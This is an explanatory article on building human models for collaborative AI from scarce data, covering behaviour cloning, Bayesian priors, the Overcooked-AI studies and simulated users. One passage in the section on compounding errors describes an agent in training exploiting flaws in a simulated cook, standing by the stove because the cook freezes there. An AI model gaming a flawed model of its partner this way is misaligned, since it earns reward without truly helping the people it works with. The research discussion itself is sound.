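# Modelling human behaviour from limited data for collaborative AI

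## Why an AI that works with people needs a model of them, and why that takes much data

A collaborative agent is an AI system that works with a person towards a shared goal. It may be a robot in a kitchen, a car that merges into human traffic, or a language model that helps an architect with a floor plan. The agent works better if it can predict what the person will do next. Researchers usually train a model to do this on recordings of people performing the task, but few recordings exist for most tasks. They have therefore looked for ways to predict behaviour from less human data, mostly by starting from a good assumption about how people behave.

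A cook and a kitchen robot share a narrow kitchen with a counter in the middle. The cook carries onions to the stove and the robot brings plates. Each can pass the counter on either side, and when they meet on the same side they block each other. Whether a route is good for the robot depends on the side the cook takes, so the robot cannot solve this by planning only its own route.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The robot uses a policy to choose its actions. A human model is also a policy, but it is used to predict or imitate what a person would do. For example, it might give a cook with full hands a 0.8 probability of passing left and a 0.2 probability of passing right.

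An agent trained without a model of people may work badly with them, even if it can beat them in competition. Self-play trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) with copies of itself as partners, and it has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In a two-player contest, an opponent's mistake can only help. In the paper's small example, an agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the shared-reward version, the agent heads for an outcome worth 8 points, which requires the human to pick the matching branch. The human picks the other one, and both end up with 1 point, the worst result available. Self-play agents also develop habits that people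 don't share. In a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked, they usually went round a ring-shaped kitchen in one fixed direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

### Training with a stand-in for the person

The alternative is to learn a human model first, then train the agent with it as a partner. The simplest way to learn one is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Each recorded moment is one training example, with the situation as the input and the person's action as the correct output.

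Training then lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *p* over the recorded moments, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. The loss for a moment is 0.22 if the model gave that action a probability of 0.80, and 3.0 if it gave it 0.05. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the cross-entropy than predictions that treat either side as possible.

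Next, the engineers put the human model inside the simulator. To the robot, the cook is then another changing part of the environment, like the soup on the stove. At every step the simulator draws an action for the cook from the human model, applies it together with the robot's action, and returns the new situation and any reward. This turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can work on. The result approximates a best response, the policy that earns the most reward when paired with a given partner policy.

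No person has to be present for this training, which matters because reinforcement learning needs so much practice. Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 recorded time steps of human play for each kitchen, while their agents trained for millions of simulated steps. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes keeping a real person in the loop throughout training as unfeasible.

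Developers of language-model assistants now use the same loop, usually with another language model playing the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that these simulated users are predictable and cooperative, and write more tidily than people do. The problem extends to testing, which often uses a human proxy (a trained model that stands in for real people). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front than the people did and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. A best response to such a simulated user may be a poor response to a person, and testing with similar simulated users would not reveal this.

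### Why the recordings run short

Human data is slow to collect. In *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), 50 professionals recorded 115 hours of their own work with AI agents, for $100 each plus a bonus for extra time. Annotators then marked whether the professionals adopted, modified or rejected the agents' contributions, which produced 692 labels, or about one for every ten minutes of recording. Even the strongest general models do not make this data unnecessary. When asked to forecast the professionals' responses, GPT-6 reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 51.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 39.1%. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for researchers, who can either pay for human studies that do not scale or use benchmarks that involve no humans. Most of the machine learning community has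 chosen the benchmarks.

Even a simple task contains far more situations than anyone can record. Yang and colleagues estimate that a kitchen of 7 by 5 squares has about 10<sup>13</sup> possible layouts, and each layout allows a great many arrangements of cooks, onions and plates. A human model has to predict behaviour reasonably well in nearly all of these situations after training on only a handful.

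Some recorded moments are also more useful than others. In the human Overcooked data that Yang and colleagues used, roughly 40% to 65% of all actions were "wait", probably because the game's clock runs faster than people can usefully act. Suppose a person waits 55% of the time and divides the rest evenly among five other actions. A model that ignores the kitchen and always predicts those percentages has a cross-entropy of 1.41, better than the 1.79 of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all six actions, even though it has learned nothing about when a person picks up an onion. Yang and colleagues found much the same problem in a network trained only on their data, which overpredicted waiting and so had a cross-entropy about as low as that of better models. In the data of Hayati and colleagues, only 104 of the 692 labels are rejections, which are presumably the most useful for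 an agent to predict.

People also differ from one another. If one cook always passes left and another always passes right, a model trained on both predicts an even chance for each side, which describes neither cook. Pooling data from more people makes the average more precise but doesn't fix this. Pooling can also hide which people the model serves badly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in which simulated users were the worst stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

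The last difficulty is that a new agent can lead people into situations that the recordings never covered, because it acts differently from the people or earlier machines that the recordings usually show. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), reproduced this in a driving simulator with a simulated human driver. A robot car had to merge in front of the human's car to get round two trucks. They trained a neural network to predict the driver from recordings in which the robot car held a constant speed nearby, so the driver had reacted only mildly. The network never came to predict that the driver would brake to make room, and the robot never merged. Fresh recordings with the current robot did not help, because the robot did not attempt the merge and so the driver's response to it could not be recorded.

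Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that people also change their behaviour in response to the system they deal with, so an engineer also has to consider how people will predict and interpret the machine. For example, a cook who has been blocked twice on the left may start going right, and behaviour cloning from old recordings cannot capture that change.

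### How small errors build up

Suppose a model of human behaviour picks the wrong action in only 1% of steps. Its chance of finishing a 400-step game without a mistake is 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or about 2%. Each mistake also changes what follows. A simulated cook who turns the wrong way at the counter may end up where no recorded cook ever stood. The model's next prediction there is worse, and the one after that may be worse still, so the game may contain more than the four bad steps expected if each mistake affected only one step.

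Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the clone errs in situations the original person visits, *T* the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the original + *T*²ε.

The square comes from a worst case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), where the clone never recovers from its first error and loses that step and every later one. With an error rate of ε per step, the first error occurs at step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss in a 400-step task is about 303 steps. At 0.1%, it is about 19 steps in a 200-step task and about 71 in a 400-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

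Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. As a remedy, they propose letting the clone act, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, adding the answers to the data and retraining. The procedure is sensible, but using it to model people means calling them back for every round.

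*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can often avoid the *T*² growth in error that long seemed unavoidable. The paper measures the share of runs in which the clone differs from the expert anywhere, rather than the number of wrong steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this share is the same along the expert's path and the clone's, because the two paths coincide until the first disagreement. The paper proves that training a clone with cross-entropy keeps the share below a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of recorded runs and does not depend on their length. Longer runs offer more chances to make a mistake, but each one also contains more examples to learn from. The extra error then grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². The 1% arithmetic still holds, but the error rate per step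 need not stay at 1% when the task gets longer.

The proof assumes that the model applies one shared rule at every step, as nearly all neural networks do. It also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which is less true of people. For an expert who varies, the number of recordings needed in the worst case again grows with *T*². It grows linearly if no single deviation can change the later outcome by more than a fixed amount. A kitchen probably comes close to meeting this condition, since a cook who turns the wrong way loses a few seconds. Finally, the theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using a neural network as the expert and giving the clone the same network design, which nobody can do when the expert is a person.

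Using the human model to train a robot adds another problem. The theorem compares clone and expert in the same environment, but the cook's environment includes its partner, which is now a robot in training. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the errors this exposes in the model. For example, if the simulated cook freezes whenever the robot stands by the stove, and the freezing earns the robot reward, the robot will learn to stand there.

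### What a prior does

A prior is the set of assumptions about a person's behaviour built into a model before it is trained on that person's data. Updating the prior on observed behaviour gives the posterior. Every human model has a prior, even if its designers never chose one. Yang and colleagues make this point about neural networks. A network with random initial weights tends to give all actions similar probabilities, about one in six each in their kitchens. Training changes the weights only as far as the data require, so with few recordings the random start works like a prior that people behave almost at random, and much of the data is needed to correct it.

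The kitchen counter shows how much the choice matters. Let *q* be the long-run share of passes on which a particular cook goes left. A common way to express a prior about such a share is the Beta distribution, whose two numbers act like imaginary earlier observations: Beta(*a*, *b*) counts as *a* passes on the left and *b* on the right. After *L* real passes on the left and *R* on the right, the predicted probability that the next one is on the left is

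(*a* + *L*) / (*a* + *b* + *L* + *R*).

All three priors in the table initially give left a probability of 0.50. The cook then passes left three times in a row.

| Prior | What it assumes | After 3 left | After 3 left, 1 right | After 90 left, 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | every value of *q* is equally likely | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | people have firm habits, left or right | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
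| Beta(20, 20) | people choose nearly at random | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Beta(0.2, 0.2) is a small population model, meaning a model of how behaviour is distributed across people, and it serves as the prior for a new person. Under this model, most cooks are close to "always left" or "always right", and this cook is equally likely to be either kind. An engineer could estimate its two numbers from several earlier cooks. If cooks really are like that, three observations are nearly enough. With the Beta(20, 20) prior, it would take 300 left passes in a row to reach the same 0.94.

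A prior can also be wrong in the other direction, by expecting firm habits from a cook who chooses at random. Such a cook will pass on the same side three times running in one case out of four, and the firm-habits prior then gives a probability of 0.94 to a side the cook takes half the time. Its expected cross-entropy on the next pass is 1.45, where the best possible is 0.69, and a robot that relies on the prediction will be in the way on half the trips. The error shrinks quickly, however. One pass on the right lowers the 0.94 to 0.73, because this prior counts as less than half an observation, while Beta(20, 20) counts as forty. After a hundred passes, the first two priors give nearly the same predictions. But no amount of data can correct a prior that gives some behaviour a probability of exactly zero.

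Swamy and colleagues tested this trade-off in their driving task. Alongside the neural network, they trained a model that assumed the driver pursues a reward made of progress, lane-keeping and distance from other cars, with only the weights unknown. With this structured model, the robot managed to merge using the mild recordings alone. The network did comparably well only after the researchers added recordings from a robot that already drove ideally, and it needed about ten times as much data. They then made the model's assumption false by giving the simulated driver blind spots, a short planning horizon or aggressive tendencies. The structured model still performed better with little data, and with enough data the network matched it in most cases but did not surpass it. The structured model's success was partly luck, because some of its wrong predictions happened to offset the robot's short-sighted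 planning. Swamy and colleagues expect that flexible models will usually perform better given enough data of the right kind.

Real human choices between gambles show the same crossover. Ho and Griffiths report that in a 2015 prediction contest with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory. But a mixture of the classic theories did just as well and reached high accuracy with far less data.

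## The 2019 Overcooked study: a human model from a few dozen games

Carroll and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing a cooking game, trained models to imitate them, and measured whether agents that trained with such a model worked better with real people. Their game, Overcooked-AI, has become a standard test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers use Overcooked for this purpose, and they still build their own simulated people from the 2019 recordings.

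### The game and the recordings

Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, wait, or "interact" with the square in front, for example to pick up an onion. The agents' test games last 400 steps. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, most of them to make a particular kind of coordination hard.

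| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Recorded human games |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel round the same narrow loop | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round | 15 |

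The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played games of about 1,200 steps. The researchers kept 76 games after discarding those that ended early and those in which two people scored less than roughly what one could have scored alone.

They then randomly split each kitchen's games in half. One half trained a clone for agents to practise with, and the other trained a separate clone to serve as the human proxy in tests. Each clone therefore learned from only six to nine games, although every game supplied two recordings, one for each cook.

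The researchers described each situation with 64 numbers, chosen by hand, so that cloning would work with so few games. Most give the positions, relative to the cook, of the other cook, the serving point, the nearest onion, plate and soup, and the nearest pot at each stage from empty to ready. The rest give the cook's own position, the direction the cook faces and whether an empty counter is next to the cook. The reinforcement learning agents received a complete map of the kitchen instead.

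This list of numbers acts as a prior that cooks act on where useful things are relative to them, so a clone that has learned to fetch an onion two squares to its left can do so elsewhere in the kitchen. Yang and colleagues, who gave their human models the full map and started them from optimal play, say that earlier cloning work in Overcooked needed the simplified description to learn anything meaningful. The list reduces the data needed, but someone has to know the game well enough to write it, and the clone cannot learn a habit that depends on anything the list leaves out. For example, the list contains no history, so the clone cannot react to what its partner did earlier.

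The clones sometimes repeated an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule making a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) says clones stay in one place most of the time because the data set is small, and that this makes results hard to compare between studies. Even with the rule, pairs of clones played about as well as average people only in the first three kitchens, and scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

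### Results with the proxy and with people

Carroll and colleagues compared three trained agents. The first learned by self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with one another, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The third, the clone-trained agent, learned a best response to the practice clone.

Agents that practised with a competent clone from the first game tended to let it do all the work. So in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

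The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the practice clone, which had only learned to imitate. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy, coming closer to the score of the researchers' benchmark, an agent that had trained with the proxy itself.

They also tested planning programs, which search ahead for good moves, in two of the kitchens. A planner that assumed an optimal partner did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a much faster partner. It did well when it was given the proxy's exact policy. But when it was given the practice clone's policy instead, it and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing, even though both clones were modelled on the same group of players. Nothing broke the loop because the researchers had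 removed all randomness from the clones to keep the calculation manageable.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The clone-trained agent outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, though smaller than when it played with the proxy. In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together.

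These results exclude 41 games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the lead over the population agent remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agent narrowly did not (*p* = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense in a test of cooperation, but a robot in a real kitchen would also meet people who test it this way.

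### Why a poor clone still helped

A self-play agent learns to work with a partner who does exactly the other half of its routine. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood idle, waiting for the person to deliver the soup from the top pot. The clone-trained agent had trained with a partner that used both pots and learned to do the same.

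Carroll and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how well each policy predicted the participants' actions. The self-play policy did badly, often giving almost no probability to the action the person took. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss on one action to 6.9, compared with 1.79 for a uniform random guess. The clones predicted far better. A self-play agent in effect models its partner as itself, so even a mediocre clone is an improvement. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a very poor model, the clone-trained agent did less well.

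People also made up for some of the self-play agents' rigidity. In Cramped Room, these agents always carried soup to the serving point by the same route, even when someone was in the way. Participants noticed and kept clear, which the proxy could not learn to do. This is probably part of why the gap between agents was smaller in the human study.

Training with the clone may instead have helped because the clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. This variety would help even if the clone were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population training and planning both did badly, even though population training should also add variety and planners can handle any situation. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.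 If so, much of the benefit could come from simulation, without any human games.

### Testing the clones in unusual situations

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, examined what happens outside ordinary play. They designed four new kitchens and recorded 28 to 31 human games in each. The earlier clones were of little use in these kitchens because each was trained on games from a single kitchen and took its position in that kitchen as an input.

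The idea of a unit test comes from software engineering, where programmers check that a program gives the right output in a specific case. Here, each test places the agent in a situation where the right action would be obvious to a person. For example, a finished soup is on a counter, or the agent is blocking a partner trying to deliver one. The score is the share of attempts in which the agent responds correctly in time.

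On average, the best clone for each kitchen passed 21% of the tests with an unusual kitchen state, 45% of those that depended on what the partner was doing, and 29% of those in which the agent had to notice over several steps that its partner had stopped playing or was acting at random. The researchers also hand-built a human model that chooses a task, plans a route, and pauses and makes mistakes as people do, with settings fitted to human games. It passed 81%, 74% and 53% of the same tests, respectively. Average reward with a range of simulated partners barely reflected the clones' weakness in unusual situations. It was 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the hand-built model.

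None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. The researchers then started each training game from a situation in the human recordings, using the data as a source of situations rather than as examples of behaviour. Scores rose on nearly every kind of test, but average reward with simulated partners stayed level or fell. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both measures, even though all 20 learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers would have needed far more games from each player to clone each one separately.

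### The human proxy as a test instrument

A proxy is always available, costs almost nothing per game and follows the same policy with every agent. Carroll and colleagues could run 100 games per pairing for each of five training runs. Tests with people are much noisier. In early trials, Knott and colleagues found that human players varied so much that only a huge sample would have shown which agents were more robust. According to *ZSC-Eval* (2023), cloned proxies like those in the 2019 study are the most widely used test partners in Overcooked research.

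The main weakness is that the proxy closely resembles the clone used for training. In the 2019 study, both learned from the same pool of games and used the same 64 numbers, network design and rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. If both clones tend to freeze in the same corner, an agent can learn to work around this and earn a higher test score without getting better at playing with people. For this reason, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) excludes clone-trained agents from its proxy tests and judges them by their games with people.

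Similar caution applies to the results of Knott and colleagues. Agents trained with ten clones and ten hand-built models earned a much higher average reward than agents trained only with clones, but the unit tests showed little difference in robustness. The researchers think the most likely reason for the higher reward is that the test partners were also ten clones and ten hand-built models.

A proxy also cannot show behaviour that its recordings lack. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play, which uses simulated partners and no human games, ignored this preference and helped make worthless soups that mixed onions and tomatoes. Testing the agent with a proxy cloned from onion-only games would not have revealed this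 problem.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) defends proxies on the ground that, in the 2019 study, scores with the proxy correlated well with scores with people. The clone-trained agent did score highest with both, but that study tested only three agents with people, and the proxy exaggerated the differences between them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support. It tested seven training methods in all five kitchens, with proxies and with 40 people, and the same method came first in every kitchen with both kinds of partner. That method used no human data, so it could not have gained from practising with a clone similar to the proxy. Proxies therefore seem most trustworthy for comparing agents that have never trained with a clone.

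### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) directly tested the rival explanation for the clone's success. They distinguish two reasons why an agent may fail with a new partner. The two may follow incompatible conventions, as when two cooks keep blocking each other because they go round the kitchen in different directions, or the partner may create a situation that the agent never met in training. When Gessler and colleagues played with the 2019 agents, including the clone-trained ones, and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This was the second kind of failure, since the agents had not learned what to do with plates left there and the plates did not conflict with any convention.

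To measure how much the second problem matters, the researchers trained ten agents separately by self-play. They then trained ten more the same way, but regularly paired these agents with one another, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started further training from the saved situations. No agent trained with another as its partner, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores for agents playing with their own copies and with the other separately trained agents.

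| Kitchen | Standard training: own copy | Standard training: other agents | Added situations: own copy | Added situations: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, so the original game is a poor test of coordination. In Forced Coordination, the gap almost disappeared, which fits this conclusion well. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, scores with other agents more than doubled, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Clashing conventions, such as the direction of travel, may explain some of these remaining gaps.

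Part of the clone's benefit in the 2019 study may have come from the variety it added to training, which weakens the study as evidence for the value of human data. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained one self-play agent on a vast number of computer-generated kitchens, with no human data, and tested it with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not trained in. It outscored self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those kitchens. It scored below the best specialist method, but participants rated it more highly and collided with it less. Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with varied partners as well as varied kitchens. With 73 people in the same two kitchens, it outscored all five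 other methods, including Jha and colleagues'.

These experiments show that an agent can overcome much of the weakness of self-play without human data. They leave open whether a human model would add anything, because neither study with people included a clone-trained agent, and Gessler and colleagues tested agents only with other agents. The 2019 planners could handle any situation but still did badly when they expected a partner to move faster than it did, which is evidence that variety alone is not enough. Human recordings are an obvious way to learn how fast people move.

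Gessler and colleagues also built new kitchens in which conventions matter more. In some of them, only one cook can see which soup to make, and a wrong delivery loses points. Agents that train together invent signals that other partners don't understand, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one such kitchen, a cook can press a button to reveal the recipe for a points penalty. Self-play agents averaged 154 points there with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents. Training them on additional situations raised their score with other agents only to −17. In another kitchen, the only clue to the recipe is what the informed cook puts in the pot. There, the additional situations raised the score with other agents from 36 to 112, well short of the 170 they earned with copies of themselves.

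An agent in such a kitchen has to know how its partner will read a signal, and it can't learn that from wider practice alone. It could learn it from recordings of people, at least where people already share a convention. Human data is therefore probably more useful in these kitchens than in the original five, though nobody has yet tested this with human players.

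## Starting the human model from optimal play

A clone trained on a few games has to learn both how to make soup and how people make it. Yang and colleagues' Optimal Behavior Prior separates these tasks by first training an agent to play nearly perfectly in simulation, then using human games to make it play more like a person. The method assumes that people act closer to optimally than randomly, in that they may be slow or take detours but usually get the onion into the pot.

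Unlike the 2019 clones, the human model was also meant to work in any kitchen.

### From self-play to a collaborative agent

Training starts with self-play. The agent plays about 600 million steps across some 1.5 million kitchen layouts, so it cannot rely on one memorised routine and has to learn skills that carry over to new layouts, such as finding an onion and a free route to the pot.

The researchers then copy the agent's weights into the human model, which has the same network design, so it starts out playing just like the self-play agent. They fine-tune it on human games with behaviour cloning and stop training when the cross-entropy on held-out games starts to rise.

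In a second version, the researchers freeze every layer except the last, so fine-tuning cannot change their weights. The frozen layers reduce the kitchen to 64 numbers that proved useful in self-play, and the last layer turns these into probabilities for the six actions. This leaves only about 390 weights to adjust, compared with over 27,000 in the first three layers alone. Fine-tuning on a few games is then less likely to damage what the network learned in self-play. Jha and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained their many-kitchen agent further in one kitchen. It cooperated better with new partners there but did worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

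Finally, a collaborative agent learns a best response to the finished human model by training with it for another 100 million steps in new layouts. This agent also starts from the self-play weights.

### In what sense the initial weights are a prior

Yang and colleagues call the initial weights a prior and cite two papers in support. In *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) start with a distribution of random initial weights and follow how each training step transforms that distribution. They show that the weights reached by stopping before convergence can be treated as a sample from an approximate posterior.

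Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, give a more concrete result for linear models with squared error. Taking *k* training steps from a set of initial weights gives exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior centred on the starting point. A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose the weight starts at *w*<sub>0</sub>, the data alone favour *w*\*, and each step closes 10% of the remaining gap. After *k* steps the weight is

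*w*<sub>*k*</sub> = *w*\* + 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*\*).

After 10 steps, 35% of the gap remains, so the result is an average of the starting value, with weight 0.35, and the value that best fits the data, with weight 0.65. A Gaussian prior produces the same kind of average. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the gap remains and the prior has almost no influence. For deep networks like the one in Overcooked, the equivalence between early stopping and a Gaussian prior is not exact, though early stopping still favours network weights near their starting values.

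Freezing a layer means treating its weights as certain, so no data can correct them. If people's choices depend on a feature of the kitchen that the self-play agent learned to ignore, training only the last layer cannot recover it.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object to calling initial weights a prior. They criticise a different method, which prepares a network to learn artificial languages from few examples, but their argument applies more widely. They argue that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses that takes part in the training objective, whereas initial weights are a single hypothesis and leave the objective unchanged. They trained one of the prepared networks for 55 passes through the data, where the original method used 6 to 15, and it overfitted in all 56 test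 languages. A Bayesian learner normally resists overfitting however long it trains. They accept that early stopping could in theory act as a prior, but doubt that a fixed number of passes would strike the right balance.

The objection partly applies here too, because Yang and colleagues also fine-tune with ordinary cross-entropy. But their stopping rule is better, since it depends on held-out games instead of a fixed count. Rereading the same three passes at the counter would not change a Beta prior's prediction, whereas each further epoch of training on the recordings weakens the influence of the initial weights. "Prior" therefore describes the method fairly only if training stops early.

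### The simulated human and the test kitchens

The human games in the experiment came from a simulated human built by Yang and colleagues. It picks its next task, plans a route and follows it, except that at each step it waits with probability 0.5. They fitted this probability to how often the players recorded by Knott and colleagues had waited. Using a simulated human let them compare each model with the true source of the data, which is impossible with real people.

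The simulated human played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, drawn from the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> possible layouts. According to the main text, half of these games were for training and half for testing. The appendix instead gives 32,000 training steps, the number both cooks together would produce in all 40 games, but the training set is small by either count.

The researchers chose five other kitchens for the evaluation, ranging from the easiest to the hardest in the distribution. Two cooks can work in separate areas in the easy kitchens, but they have to get past each other in narrow passages in the hard ones.

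The models took as input a full description of the kitchen, a grid of 26 × 7 × 5 values (910 numbers). This replaced a hand-made list of 66 numbers like the one in the 2019 study, so the network had to learn which facts about a kitchen matter.

### Similar prediction error, very different play

The table compares the three human models. The first loss is the cross-entropy on the training games, and the second is the average for the evaluation kitchens.

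| Human model | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Play with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone, random initial weights | 1.34 | 1.60 | No deliveries in any kitchen |
| Clone started from optimal play | 1.09 | 1.70 | Delivers soup, with a score much closer to the simulated human's |
| The same, with all but the last layer frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 | Delivers soup, and generally scores higher in the harder kitchens |

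The plain clone had the lowest evaluation loss of the three, but it got stuck after beginning some of the early tasks and never served a soup. The self-play agent, without fine-tuning, scored far higher than the simulated human but predicted the human's actions very badly, partly because the agent never waited.

Much of this odd result comes from waiting, which made up about 55% of the simulated human's actions. The plain clone overpredicted waiting, so its loss on the steps where the simulated human waited was lower than that of the simulated human's own policy. The clones started from optimal play gave waiting a more realistic probability.

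Two models with the same loss can play very differently. Suppose a person waits on half of all steps. Model A gives waiting a probability of 0.75 and each of the other five actions 0.05. Model B gives waiting 0.5, one favoured action 0.4, and each of the remaining four 0.025. When the person acts, they choose B's favoured action 40% of the time. Both models then have a cross-entropy of 1.64. But A chooses at random among the five actions when it acts, so it would almost never put three onions in a pot and then fetch a plate. When B acts, it usually does something useful. Many of B's wrong predictions may also be harmless in play, for example when it goes round the left side of a counter and the person takes an equally short route on the right.

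The losses are also high in absolute terms. Always predicting the average share of each action would give a loss of 1.41, lower than that of all three models. The lowest possible loss is about 0.69, because the simulated human effectively chooses between waiting and its planned action with equal probability. The prior let the model cook in unfamiliar kitchens, but the model still predicted individual actions poorly there. Starting from optimal play produced the largest gap between training and evaluation loss, probably because the model more often assigned high probability to wrong actions in new kitchens.

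More data from the evaluation kitchen improved prediction far more. Clones trained on 16,000 steps from a single evaluation kitchen reached a loss of 1.10 without the prior and 1.12 with it, though Yang and colleagues suspect that these networks partly memorised the games.

Matching the human score is not enough to make a good human model either. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that had memorised its training games would match it exactly. Driving research also shows that a model can resemble people more closely and still perform worse. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared a leading imitation model with an agent that learned mostly by self-play in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The imitation model drove more like the recorded drivers, with a realism score of 0.755 against 0.725, but caused collisions in 1.6% of test scenarios against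 the agent's 0.7%.

How much prediction errors matter also depends on the task. In an earlier version of their driving experiment, Swamy and colleagues had the robot car approach from behind to make the driver move over. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan because they also had the driver leaving the lane.

### Training agents with the improved models

Yang and colleagues then paired each collaborative agent with the simulated human in the five evaluation kitchens. The agents that were best responses to the two human models that started from optimal play earned the highest scores in almost all of the kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. These agents kept out of the simulated human's way, while the self-play agent often forced it to change its route.

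The self-play agent still did better than the best response to the plain clone. Since that best response had started from the self-play weights, training with a bad human model seems to have made a good agent worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that, without a good enough human model, assuming an optimal partner works well in Overcooked. Training with a clone did help in the 2019 result, but those clones had the hand-made description and could at least cook.

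The agents also played well in kitchens they had never seen. In most of the evaluation kitchens, the best response to a human model started from optimal play matched or beat a version trained in that kitchen with a human model based on games played there. If this holds with real people, engineers would not need to record new games for every kitchen.

### How much human data the method saved

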